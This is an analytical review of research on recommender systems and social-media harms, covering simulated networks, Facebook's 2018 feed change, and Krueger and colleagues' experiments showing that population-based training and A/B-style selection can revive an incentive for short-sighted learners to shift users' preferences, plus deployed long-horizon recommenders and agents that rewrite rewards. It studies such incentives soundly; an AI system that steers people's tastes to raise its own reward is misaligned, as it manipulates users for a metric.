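In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested whether the familiar problems of social media appear without a complex ranking algorithm. They used a language model to simulate 500 users, each with a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something from their timeline or follow someone.

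The simulated users mostly followed others of the same political affiliation, and the average result corresponds to about 92 percent of follower links. A tenth of the users held 75 to 80 percent of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was almost zero. Larooij and Törnberg attribute these results to reposting. People repost what provokes them, others discover new accounts through those reposts, and the accounts they follow determine what they see next.

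They conclude that the problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or optimization for engagement. This is an overstatement, because half of each timeline consisted of popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow, which is a simple form of ranking by engagement. When the researchers replaced those posts with the most recent ones, the largest following fell from 203 users to 56, and the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Partisan sorting did not decrease, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger. In this simulation, ranking by popularity caused much of the concentration of attention but not the partisan clusters.

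Showing the simulated users more posts from the other side also had little effect on whom they followed, which fits the demand argument. But the simulation can't test for steering, because none of its models learn from users' responses.

Segregated communities can even arise when nobody wants them. In *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity*, Törnberg (2026) simulated 2,000 people, each with one of two fixed opinions, spread randomly over 20 online communities. Each person repeatedly met ten members of their community. If at most one agreed, the person moved to another community chosen at random.

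In an evenly mixed community, the chance of meeting so few allies is 11 in 1,024, or about 1 percent per round. But each departure leaves the remaining people on that side with fewer allies, which makes them more likely to leave too. Within 50 rounds the communities were almost completely segregated, although everyone would have tolerated being heavily outnumbered. When Törnberg added a filter that showed people more posts they agreed with, it sometimes reduced segregation, because fewer people felt isolated enough to leave. This result is awkward for both the demand argument and critics of algorithms, because the users' behaviour produced segregation they weren't looking for.

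The main weakness of the demand argument is that a recommender can strengthen a pattern that would arise without it. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate 100 people discussing remote work, with and without recommendations. It measured polarization as the variance of their opinions, which ranged between −1 and 1. Without recommendations, polarization ended at 0.64. Recommending new contacts, or showing posts to more people, raised it by 0.05 to 0.12.

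Part of this increase came from the simulated users seeing more posts. When the researchers compared the versions after the same number of exposures, polarization with recommendations was between 0.68 and 0.72. The result also depends on how language models react to disagreement. After reading a message from the other side, the simulated users moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40 percent of cases, depending on the model. Human readers may react differently.

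User demand can't be the whole explanation if changing only the order of posts changes the same people's attitudes. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, describes an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, as some of the clearest evidence so far that ranking has such effects. If so, defenders of the demand argument would have to concede that ranking is a cause, but they could still maintain that users' existing wants determine the direction of the change and ranking affects only its size.

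Clicks alone can't support even this weaker claim. The University of Michigan's *Why Social Media Algorithms Send You Posts You Don’t Like* (2026) describes research on how ranking by engagement can amplify posts that clash with users' beliefs. Someone who comments angrily on such a post has engaged with it without asking to see more like it.

### The company's goal

A sceptic can also accept that feeds push people in some direction but argue that the company chooses the direction. Narayanan explains that companies want advertising revenue and returning users, but these aims don't help decide which post to show someone at a given moment, so engineers choose a form of engagement to stand in for them. YouTube, for example, ranked videos by expected clicks until 2012, when people at the company changed the goal to expected watch time because misleading and sexualized thumbnails had become ubiquitous.

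This argument is in some tension with the other two. If people are very hard to influence, companies can't steer them far either. Someone defending all three can say that companies control what people see and which posts spread, but not what people want.

The best-documented case is Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed. The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reconstructs it from internal documents. That January, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research on well-being and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to the documents, the company also had a business motive, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually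 stop using Facebook.

The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

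The change also rewarded arguments. The head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were spreading best. One post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If each counted as significant, together they carried as much weight as 480,000 likes. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 percent. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

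These accounts come from publishers and political parties that had reasons to blame Facebook, and no comparable country kept the old feed. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Still, Facebook's own data scientists took the complaints seriously and concluded that giving heavy weight to reshared material was making angry voices more prominent.

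People made most of the decisions here. Zuckerberg chose the goal, staff chose the weights, and party workers knowingly wrote harsher posts. The ranking model only had to predict who would comment. But apparently nobody at Facebook wanted an angrier feed. This is a problem for the view that companies do the steering, because a company can select for effects it did not intend when it chooses what to reward.

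A company can keep a ranking feature after learning about its harmful effects. In early 2020, Facebook's staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to be reshared through long chains of users. Early tests had shown that removing it reduced the spread of false content about civic and health topics, and the company made the change for those topics. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if it significantly reduced the company's score for "meaningful social interactions". Facebook kept the boost for other topics because of its effect on that score, whether or not anyone wanted its other effects.

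Narayanan describes a similar choice. Facebook trained a model to recognize posts that surveyed users considered "bad for the world". The first version demoted objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker version. Both cases show that a company's engagement tests can lead it to keep something its own staff are trying to remove, but neither establishes that users' tastes had changed.

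Narayanan thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of their algorithms. Facebook later cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. He suspects that this gave publishers a new reason to post divisive material, which reliably attracts comments, though no internal documents confirm it. He thinks engineers lack control partly because, on principle, they try to treat all permitted content neutrally and rely on the algorithm to identify what users want.

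The company argument would be weaker if a target kept changing users in ways that staff had not predicted and could not undo by altering the weights. Sceptics would then have to concede that a company can choose a target without choosing how the system reaches it. They could still hold the company responsible, since it decides whether to keep the system running. The evidence from Facebook is mixed. Removing the boost for civic and health posts had the effect staff wanted, but the original change, according to their own memos, made the feed angrier.

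## Whether short-sighted training keeps the incentive out of reach

If training a recommender only on immediate responses reliably prevents steering, Russell's argument applies only to recommenders trained over longer horizons. But companies also select models by their A/B test results, which may bring back the incentive to steer. Krueger and colleagues call this kind of selection process an outer loop. They used two small tests and their news simulation to check whether it can expose a short-sighted learner to the incentive again.

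### Training a population of models

For their outer loop they mostly used population-based training. Researchers at DeepMind introduced this method as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model learns, such as how far each update moves its parameters (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*). Many learners train side by side, and in Krueger and colleagues' version each cycle has four steps:

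1. Every learner trains in the ordinary way for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The program measures each learner's performance.
3. It overwrites the worst fifth of the learners with copies from the best fifth, including both their parameters and their hyperparameters.
4. It makes small random changes to the hyperparameters, and the cycle begins again.

The performance measure in step 2 can differ from the learners' training objectives, so selection can raise a score that no learner is training on. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with two learners and a score of 1.2 − (a² + b²), where a and b both start at 0.9. One learner's objective makes it shrink only a, and the other's makes it shrink only b, so each reaches only about 0.4 on its own. But if the program copies the learner that has shrunk a and changes the copy's settings so that it shrinks b, the copy can get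 close to 1.2.

The same could happen with a short-sighted learner that affects its surroundings. Its own training gives it no credit for later benefits, but if those benefits improve its measured performance, population-based training copies it. This is a strong form of selection because it copies parameters directly and repeatedly during a single training run.

### A wrong guess that makes the next one easier

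The supervised test is a guessing task. At every step the model guesses two numbers, y₁ and y₂, and its error is the sum of the squared differences between its guesses and the true values. The program draws the numbers from normal distributions:

y₁ ~ N(0, s × σ²) and y₂ ~ N(0, 1).

Both distributions centre on 0, so 0 is the most accurate guess for each number. But s is 0 if the model's previous guess for y₂ was above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. By guessing too high for y₂, the model makes the next y₁ exactly 0, and so perfectly predictable.

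A model that always guesses 0 has an average error of σ² + 1. One that always guesses just over 0.5 for y₂ has an average error of about 1.25, because the bad guess adds 0.25 but stops y₁ from varying, which removes the σ². If σ² is 1, for example, the bad guess lowers the error from 2 to about 1.25.

In ordinary training, each correction depends only on the error at that step. The bad guess makes that error larger, so training pushes the guess back towards 0. A learner passes the test if its guess for y₂ stays low, and fails if it accepts a larger error now in exchange for a smaller one later, much as a recommender might show less suitable items to make its users more predictable.

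### A game against one's own past

The reinforcement learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

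Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, whatever the previous move was, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. Constant cooperation earns 0 per step, constant defection earns −1/2, and alternating between them averages −1/4.

With a discount factor of γ, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and adds a later reward worth γ, so it is the better choice if γ is above 1/2. The learners in the test had a γ of 0 and should have defected every time. Despite the name, defecting is the desired behaviour, because a designer who sets γ to 0 wants the learner to ignore later rewards. Cooperation stands for any action that gives up reward now for more later, including changing a reader's tastes.

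Learners passed both tests without population-based training. With it, large populations that copied at short intervals often failed. Their guesses for y₂ rose in one test, and the players cooperated in the other. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners in the game. A larger population is more likely to include a learner that does unusually well by investing in the future, and shorter intervals give the program more chances to copy it. Each learner's objective was unchanged, so a discount factor of 0 was not enough to keep the incentive hidden.

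### How selection brings the incentive back

One explanation is that selection works over a longer time than training does. After ten steps, a learner that has always cooperated earns 0 per step and one that has always defected earns −1/2, so the program copies the cooperator. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

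However, population-based training also led to cooperation when the interval was a single step. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between a learner's present and past behaviour. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to be in a better position.

In one example, five learners all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The table shows what happens next when the program replaces the worst learner with a copy of the best after every step.

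| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3–5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 1 over 2 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 over 1 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2 |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 3 over 2 |

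Defection spreads at first, but by the third step both defectors are earning less because of their own earlier moves, and the program soon replaces them. But if all the others are defecting, a lone cooperator earns −1 on its first move and the program overwrites it. One-step selection can therefore preserve cooperation that is already common, but is less able to start it.

Correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. The researchers showed this with Q-learning and a γ of 0, which here means estimating the value of each move by averaging the rewards it has earned. The learner made a random move on a tenth of the steps. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2. But a learner that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, earning −1/2, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, earning 0, so cooperation can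 look as good as defection or better.

In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating most of the time, and in the other 20 it learned to defect. In longer runs, some learners were still mostly cooperating after 50,000 steps. These failures to defect depended on a special start, in which the researchers gave the learner an artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting after a defection and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

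This is weak evidence that an ordinary short-sighted recommender would make the same mistake. The learner in the game cannot see its previous move. If it could, it would learn that defecting earns more in both situations. Recommenders usually have a record of what each person has seen and clicked on, which helps them avoid the error. But that record may not fully show how a person's tastes have changed.

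### The simulated news service

The tests are deliberately simple, so Krueger and colleagues also applied population-based training to the news simulation described earlier, which has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each recommendation slightly raises a user type's interest in one type of article, lowers its interest in the others, and changes its loyalty.

Twenty learners each ran their own copy of the service, all starting with the same mix of users. Every 10 steps, the program replaced the parameters of the less accurate learners with those of the more accurate ones. It did not change the hyperparameters. The researchers ran 20 trials with this selection and 20 without it, using matching random seeds.

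With selection, accuracy improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. Users in the simulation drift under any recommender, but Krueger and colleagues found that selection increased the drift, even though each learner was still training only to predict the current click.

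More accurate recommenders may cause more drift simply because they show people what they already like, as in DeepMind's earlier simulation of degenerating interests. The researchers also compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. At low accuracy, selection produced less drift than the baseline, and it produced more only above 60 percent accuracy. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

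This comparison is inconclusive because drift can itself raise accuracy, so grouping the results by accuracy mixes better predictions with users who are easier to predict. The small tests are therefore stronger evidence that selection can reveal the incentive, while the news simulation mainly suggests what this might look like in a recommender. The simulation's results also depended on users' loyalty changing faster than their interests, and on all types of user being about equally common at the start.

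### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, the same paper proposes context swapping. The learners run in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and switch copies after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive in that copy gets the extra point. The cooperator has given up half a point to help a rival, so selection no longer favours it. This works only if there are enough copies that no learner returns to one it has already affected before the program next compares the learners.

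Context swapping reduced undesirable behaviour in both small tests to nearly the level of plain learners. It also prevented the Q-learner from cooperating most of the time. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Context swapping failed in the news simulation. It mainly slowed learning without population-based training, and had no significant effect on the speed or extent of drift with it. The researchers believe it failed because the copies had become different. One might have mostly readers who like politics and another mostly readers who like sport, so what a learner picked up in one copy could be wrong in the next. In the game, the same move is best in every copy. Learners in the news simulation didn't return to the same copy too soon, since there were 20 copies and selection happened every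 10 steps.

A real platform would face a similar difficulty. Swapping users between recommenders removes the reward for shaping those users only if the recommenders can serve each other's users about equally well. Random assignment helps at first by making the groups of users alike, but the groups diverge if the recommenders change people in different ways.

### Is A/B testing an outer loop?

Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B tests, so applying their results to companies requires inference. But the structure is similar. Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* explains that the company uses bandit algorithms to personalize its app and compares versions of them in A/B tests. The tests therefore select among short-sighted learners based on results that may include the learners' effects on users. How strongly this favours steering depends on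 how companies run their tests.

The length of the test limits which effects can influence the choice. In the earlier newspaper example, readers click on 30 news stories a month or 20 match reports. After a month of seeing match reports, they click on 35 of them a month. The newspaper could compare two versions of its feed by total clicks or by clicks in the last month only.

| Length of test | News version | Sport version | Winner on total clicks | Winner on last month's clicks |
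|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 | 20 | news | news |
| 2 months | 60 | 55 | news | sport |
| 3 months | 90 | 90 | tie | sport |
| 4 months | 120 | 125 | sport | sport |

The version that changes readers loses a short test, because the test records the early drop in clicks but not the later gain. If the test compares only clicks from its final month, that version wins sooner, since its early losses don't count. The population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' two small experiments also counted only the last step of each interval, which made it easier to select behavior that gives up reward early to gain more later.

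Most company tests seem to be short. Spotify uses two weeks as its example when explaining how to coordinate tests. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) say in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that a typical A/B test at Google lasts a few days, whereas changes in users' behaviour can take months to develop. A test this short would still favour a version that changed people within days, or one whose changes didn't reduce clicks at first.

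The number of competing versions is also small. Kohavi (2016), then at Microsoft, recommends comparing the existing system with two or three alternatives. In the game, population-based training needed large populations to produce much cooperation. But companies run many tests. Running two-week tests one after another would allow 26 a year on one part of an app, and Spotify runs 520. Lees and Martin Montull (2025) report thousands of simultaneous experiments in Meta's advertising system. Most of these tests probably concern unrelated changes, so they don't form one large population, but small advantages could still accumulate over many rounds.

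A/B tests also differ from population-based training in what they pass on to the next round. Population-based training copies the winner's exact parameters, and in the news simulation it copied nothing else. A company that adopts a new ranking design keeps the design, but retraining soon changes the parameters. If a version had shaped its users through an accidental feature of its parameters, retraining could erase that feature within days. Selection in companies is therefore more likely to preserve the effects of design choices, such as giving comments more weight.

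### Shuffling users between tests

Companies usually reassign users randomly for each new test, which resembles context swapping. If one version of the newspaper's feed has turned its readers into sports fans, the next test spreads those readers across all the versions, so no version gains an advantage.

Such tests only partly resemble context swapping, because people normally stay with the same version until a test ends. Context swapping moves learners after every step, so a learner never benefits from its own earlier effects. In a four-month test, the sport version keeps the readers it converted and receives credit for their later clicks. Reassigning users between tests therefore limits the incentive's horizon to the length of one test but doesn't remove the incentive.

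Users may be imperfectly shuffled even between tests. Spotify permanently assigns each user to one of a million groups, selects groups for each test, and then randomly assigns the users in them to versions. When tests can't share users, the groups available for a new test may come disproportionately from tests that have just ended. Spotify calculates how many days of recent history could bias the result. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) discusses such carryover effects between tests at Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

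Versions also learn from each other's data, which causes the symbiosis bias described earlier. *Measuring service level learning effects in search via query randomized experiments* points out a similar spillover in search engines. Some of a version's benefit then goes to its rivals, as in context swapping. But sharing data spreads what the system has learned about people, not the changes in the people themselves. The newspaper's rival feed might learn that match reports are popular, but the readers of that feed would not have acquired a taste for them.

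Some companies also run slower comparisons. At the start of each quarter, Spotify (2020) excludes a group of users from other tests in a given area of the product. At the end of the quarter, it tests the combined effect of all the successful changes on this group, to detect changes that help separately but not together. This does not extend the horizon to three months, however, because these users receive the changes only at the end.

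### A company that selected for changes in its users

The clearest evidence of selection for long-term effects comes from Google's search advertising. Hohnhold and colleagues studied how the ads people see affect their willingness to click on later ads. They compared two groups that both received a new version of the system. One group kept the same users throughout, while the other consisted of new users drawn each day from a large pool that normally received the old version. Both groups saw the same version on any given day, so a difference in their clicks had to come from what the users had seen before.

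In a comparison of 10 changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click gradually moved to a new level that depended on the quality of the ads. The studies typically lasted about three months. The long-term effects were often much smaller than the immediate effect of changing the ads, and small variations in the immediate effect could easily hide them. This supports the sceptics' argument that ordinary tests would rarely detect such effects by accident.

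But in 2011 Google deliberately changed its formula for ranking ads to account for how showing an ad would affect users later. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years because it had found strong long-term effects there, though short-term tests might have suggested that more ads would bring more money.

By the standard used for the newspaper, the company and its testing process together steered users, since the later clicks of changed users affected which system Google chose. Users probably benefited, because they saw fewer and better ads. Google's staff suspected the effect, designed an experiment to measure it and built the result into their objective, so the example doesn't show that an algorithm discovered the strategy on its own. Users' willingness to click on ads changed, perhaps more because of what they had learned about ad quality than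 because their tastes had changed.

Daily reshuffling could also be used to test whether a recommender company is steering its users. The company could compare two versions of its system twice, once with the same users throughout and once with new users every day. If the company would choose a different version each time, accumulated changes in users must have influenced the choice. The second comparison nearly removes the later gains, but it also removes effects on habit and on what people know about the product.

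Without such a comparison, it is easy to mistake drift for steering. A version that makes readers more partisan might keep winning because it also loads faster or shows fresher stories. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows a trait spreading this way in a toy learner. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but a trait that the researchers had correlated with quality also became more common. When they reversed the correlation, the trait became rarer. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make such traits more common. They tested it on AI model training, not on companies' A/B tests.

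### Automating the outer loop

Companies have begun to hand parts of this selection process to AI agents. Meta (2026) describes an agent that proposes changes to its ad-ranking models, trains the new versions and uses the results to plan further experiments over days or weeks. Engineers approve the plan and the computing budget. With the agent's help, three engineers produced proposals for improving eight models, work that previously took two engineers per model. *EvoRec* (2026) presents a system in which agents keep revising a recommender without human intervention. In an A/B test, the revised recommender raised revenue by 1.85 percent. *RecEvolve* (2026) reports a similar continuous process on a large production system, where people mainly observe and contribute high-level ideas.

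Population-based training failed the small tests when there were more candidates and selection was faster. But most of the extra selection happens on recorded data, where a candidate can't improve its score by changing users because their responses are already fixed. The incentive can enter only when candidates compete on live users, and AI agents can't make people's tastes change faster.

A system at YouTube combines both kinds of selection. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that continually proposes changes and scores them on recorded data. Once a day, a second agent decides which candidates to try on live users and which tests to stop. Both agents use a shared record of earlier experiments, so live results also guide later proposals. The paper formulates the task as two nested optimization problems, in which the ranking model learns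 to maximize a reward and an outer process searches for the model design and reward that do best on the company's live metrics.

Here the outer loop can do more than select among short-sighted learners, because one of the agents rewrites the reward. This agent searches the logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and uses them to propose new training targets. Wang and colleagues report that the agents devised rewards aimed at long-term engagement and that YouTube launched several of the system's changes. The ranking model they were improving is also trained by reinforcement learning to estimate the long-term value of its choices, so the designers were not relying on short-sighted training as a safeguard.

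## How far deployed recommenders plan ahead

YouTube, Pinterest, Kuaishou and other companies have deployed recommenders whose training counts users' later responses as well as their immediate response to a recommendation. The length of the period counted matters for Russell's argument, because training rewards a recommender for changing someone's tastes only if the resulting clicks fall within that period. Most of the periods that companies have published range from a few minutes to a few days, though some last weeks.

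### Planning and predicting

A recommender can take later responses into account by planning, choosing each item on the assumption that it will make its best choices afterward. It can also do so without planning, by predicting a later outcome, such as whether the person will save something later in the visit, and adding that prediction to the item's score alongside the chance of a click.

In an invented example, a feed shows a viewer two videos in an evening. It currently follows everything with a comedy clip.

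| First video | Second video | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | Comedy clip | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Introduction to pottery | Comedy clip | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Introduction to pottery | Pottery course | 2 + 10 = 12 |

A model that predicts the evening's total from the logs will start with comedy, because the logs contain only the first two rows, but a planner with accurate information about how viewers respond to the course will start with the introduction.

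Retraining can close this gap. If the feed occasionally shows the course after the introduction, the next version will learn to recommend it there. The logs will then record 12 minutes for evenings that began with pottery, and the version after that will recommend pottery first. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), which describes a YouTube system called SlateQ, explains the general principle. Each trained model estimates the value of the recommendations that produced its data, and ranking by those estimates improves on those recommendations.

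Both methods give a recommendation credit for later responses, including those from people whose tastes it has changed. A predictor with a two-month window may therefore benefit more from changing people's tastes than a planner with a ten-minute window.

A system that uses reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily plan ahead. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues at the Russian company VK point out in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) that some deployed systems, such as Kuaishou's OneRec, use reinforcement learning to match the scores of an existing ranking model rather than to optimize long-term reward. Their own recommender does plan over a listening session, with a discount factor of 0.9 per track, but they tested it only on recorded data.

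### Facebook and YouTube, 2018 and 2019

Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which push notifications to send, as Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) describe in *Horizon*. Its older models predicted clicks and "meaningful interactions" but missed effects that appeared long after a notification. The new system used Q-learning, with a neural network instead of a table to estimate the long-term value of sending or not sending. Its inputs described the person and the notification, and its reward was activity on Facebook minus a penalty for each notification sent. It sent a notification if the estimated value of sending exceeded that of not sending by a large enough margin.

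The first version learned from the older system's logs. Engineers then retrained it every day on data from its own users. In the A/B test, it performed about as well as the old system at first, then better as it learned from its own data. The paper reports a significant improvement but doesn't give its size or the discount factor. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages trained on several weeks of data and improved daily, weekly and monthly measures of activity.

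Horizon also included a tool for checking whether a problem needed reinforcement learning. One of its checks looked for a feature of the person's situation that the system's actions could change and that also predicted reward. If there was none, engineers could treat the task as a bandit problem. This check is close to Everitt and colleagues' condition for an instrumental control incentive, but the feature could be something other than a taste, such as the number of notifications the person had already received that day.

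At YouTube, Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) applied the reinforcement learning method REINFORCE to one of the models that propose videos for a separate ranking model to sort. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* says the reward reflected various user activities and was added up over 4 to 10 hours. A neural network summarized each user from the sequence of videos they had responded to and details such as the device and time of day.

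The model learned from logs less than a day old, which mostly recorded the choices of other, older recommenders. To correct for this, the training program gave each example more weight if the new model was more likely than the older ones to make that recommendation. It did not make the same correction for later recommendations, because that would have made the estimates too noisy. The model therefore valued a video partly by what happened when older recommenders chose the next ones, much like the predictor in the pottery example.

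The best-known result from this work is a 0.85 percent rise in viewing time, which came from adapting the method to recommend several videos at once. Both versions in the test used the same reward, so the test did not measure the benefit of a longer horizon.

SlateQ gives better evidence on that. YouTube's existing ranking model predicted immediate engagement, and the researchers replaced this prediction with an estimate of cumulative engagement. They kept the network structure, the inputs (the user's history, past responses and fixed attributes) and the model's other predictions. They trained the new version on pairs of consecutive visits to the home page. In a three-week test on a small fraction of users, it consistently increased engagement per session, though the paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart.

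SlateQ discounts future engagement by elapsed time, not by the number of recommendations. A visit at time t₂ counts γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c) times as much as an earlier visit at t₁, where c sets the time scale. For example, if γ were 0.9 and c were one day, engagement two days from now would count 81 percent as much as engagement now. The paper gives no values for γ or c, and says only that each user's record was cut off after "N days".

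This test resembles the comparison suggested earlier for detecting steering, in which researchers retrain a recommender with a discount factor of 0. It shows that the signal from later engagement was strong enough for a recommender to learn from, which counts against the broadest form of the weak-signal argument. But it can't show that changed tastes produced the signal, because people may have come back because they liked what they had watched.

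### Within a session or a day

Pinterest has published a planner and a predictor, both with short windows. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for videos that optimizes a single session. Its reward is the predicted probability that the user saves a video, with a discount factor of 0.75 per video. By the rule of thumb given earlier, it looks about four videos ahead. A save ten videos later counts 6 percent as much as one now.

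The planner trained in a simulator instead of on live users, and the simulator was the company's existing short-sighted model. That model uses a person's interests and recent responses to predict whether they will watch, save or hide the next video, or leave. During a simulated session, the summary of the person's interests stays fixed, and only the list of recent videos and responses changes. The planner could therefore learn that people tire of similar videos, or that one video puts them in the mood for another, but it could not learn that months of recommendations might change what they like.

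An A/B test on 40 million users compared a system that looked a few videos ahead with one that ranked videos only by the immediate chance of a save. With the first system, people watched 8.85 percent more videos, saved 3.69 percent more, and watched 15.81 percent more for at least ten seconds. Measures of diversity did not change. The large gains may partly reflect the narrow baseline, but they suggest that looking even a few videos ahead can matter.

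Pinterest's newer method predicts later outcomes. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) say they use supervised signals from observed behaviour to avoid the difficulties of methods like REINFORCE. When someone opens an image and then browses related ones, the program adds up the person's later saves, downloads and screenshots in that day's session, discounting more distant ones. The total becomes a label for the first image. The ranking model learns to predict this label alongside immediate responses, and the score combines the predictions. The paper does not give the discount factor.

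The labels cover less than a day, but the researchers chose them by looking at longer-term activity. Among users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, they looked for behaviour that preceded at least three active days in each of the next two. Saves and deep exploration predicted this change better than skimming many images. The ranking model gets no direct reward for activity in those later weeks, but that activity influenced what the company chose to reward. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes an earlier short-video system that similarly set the weights on plays, likes and shares by how they related to people's future time in the app.

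Pinterest tested its rewards on the home feed for three to four weeks. The reward for later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36 percent and the number of weekly users by 0.1 percent. The researchers also penalized images that people opened and abandoned almost at once. The first results looked good with a one-second threshold for everybody, but longer measurement showed that less-active users were returning less often. A half-second threshold for those users removed the problem.

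Another of Pinterest's rewards doubles the training weight of examples in which someone responds to an image unlike their established interests. In the live test, the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18 percent. Pinterest's staff chose to encourage new interests because they believe these keep people on the service. The model only has to learn which unfamiliar images people will respond to now, so this fits the view that the company, rather than the model, is steering people's interests.

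### Across visits

YouTube's *Learned Ranking Function*, by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), counts responses across different parts of the site. YouTube launched it first on the page where people watch videos and later on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. It ranks each video by

(chance of a click) / (chance of a click + chance of leaving) × lift,

where the lift is the total later reward expected if the person clicks on the video, minus the total expected if they leave the page. Suppose that one video has a 10 percent chance of a click, a 10 percent chance of making the person leave, and a lift of 6. It scores 3. A video with chances of 6 and 2 percent and a lift of 5 scores 3.75, and ranks higher.

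The main reward is users' satisfaction with what they watch. The inputs are other models' predictions of users' immediate behaviour, user information such as demographics, and video features such as topic. The system trains continuously on a small share of live traffic, using records from the past few days. It learns by comparing its estimates with the rewards that users later produced, so its horizon is probably also a few days, although the paper doesn't state the discount factor.

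The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 percent over a hand-designed formula, and a better model of how people click added 0.66 percent. These gains don't isolate the effect of looking ahead, but another test showed that value outside the current page mattered. When the researchers treated leaving the page as worth nothing, satisfaction from the watch page rose by 0.2 percent but the overall measure fell by 0.46 percent. YouTube's self-evolving recommender from 2026, described in the previous section, also works on a ranking model that estimates long-term value.

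Kuaishou has a planner that looks further ahead. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained it to make people return to the app sooner. If Tᵢ is the time between the end of visit i and the start of the next one, the planner tries to minimize

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

with a γ of 0.95 per visit. It doesn't discount at all within a visit. The twentieth return still counts 38 percent as much as the first. That is about four days away for someone who opens the app five times a day, and nearly three weeks away for someone who opens it once.

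The planner chooses videos only indirectly, by setting eight weights each time the app requests videos. These weights determine how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and other responses count in the ranking. Its inputs include the person's age, gender, location, general activity and responses to the last three batches of videos. With these inputs and controls, it could learn to favour videos that draw comments from a particular kind of user, but it can't easily lead someone through a planned series of political posts. Its training also rewards watch time and interactions, because the return time is known only after a visit ends and learning from that delayed reward alone is inefficient.

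The live test compared it with a standard method of tuning the same weights, and training on live responses continued throughout. The advantage grew for about 100 days, by which point people were opening the app 0.45 percent more often than those in the comparison group. The number of daily users was 0.2 percent higher, and the share returning within a day was 0.053 percent higher. The researchers attribute the growth to continued training. Habits that users formed during the test could also have contributed, since the same people stayed in each group.

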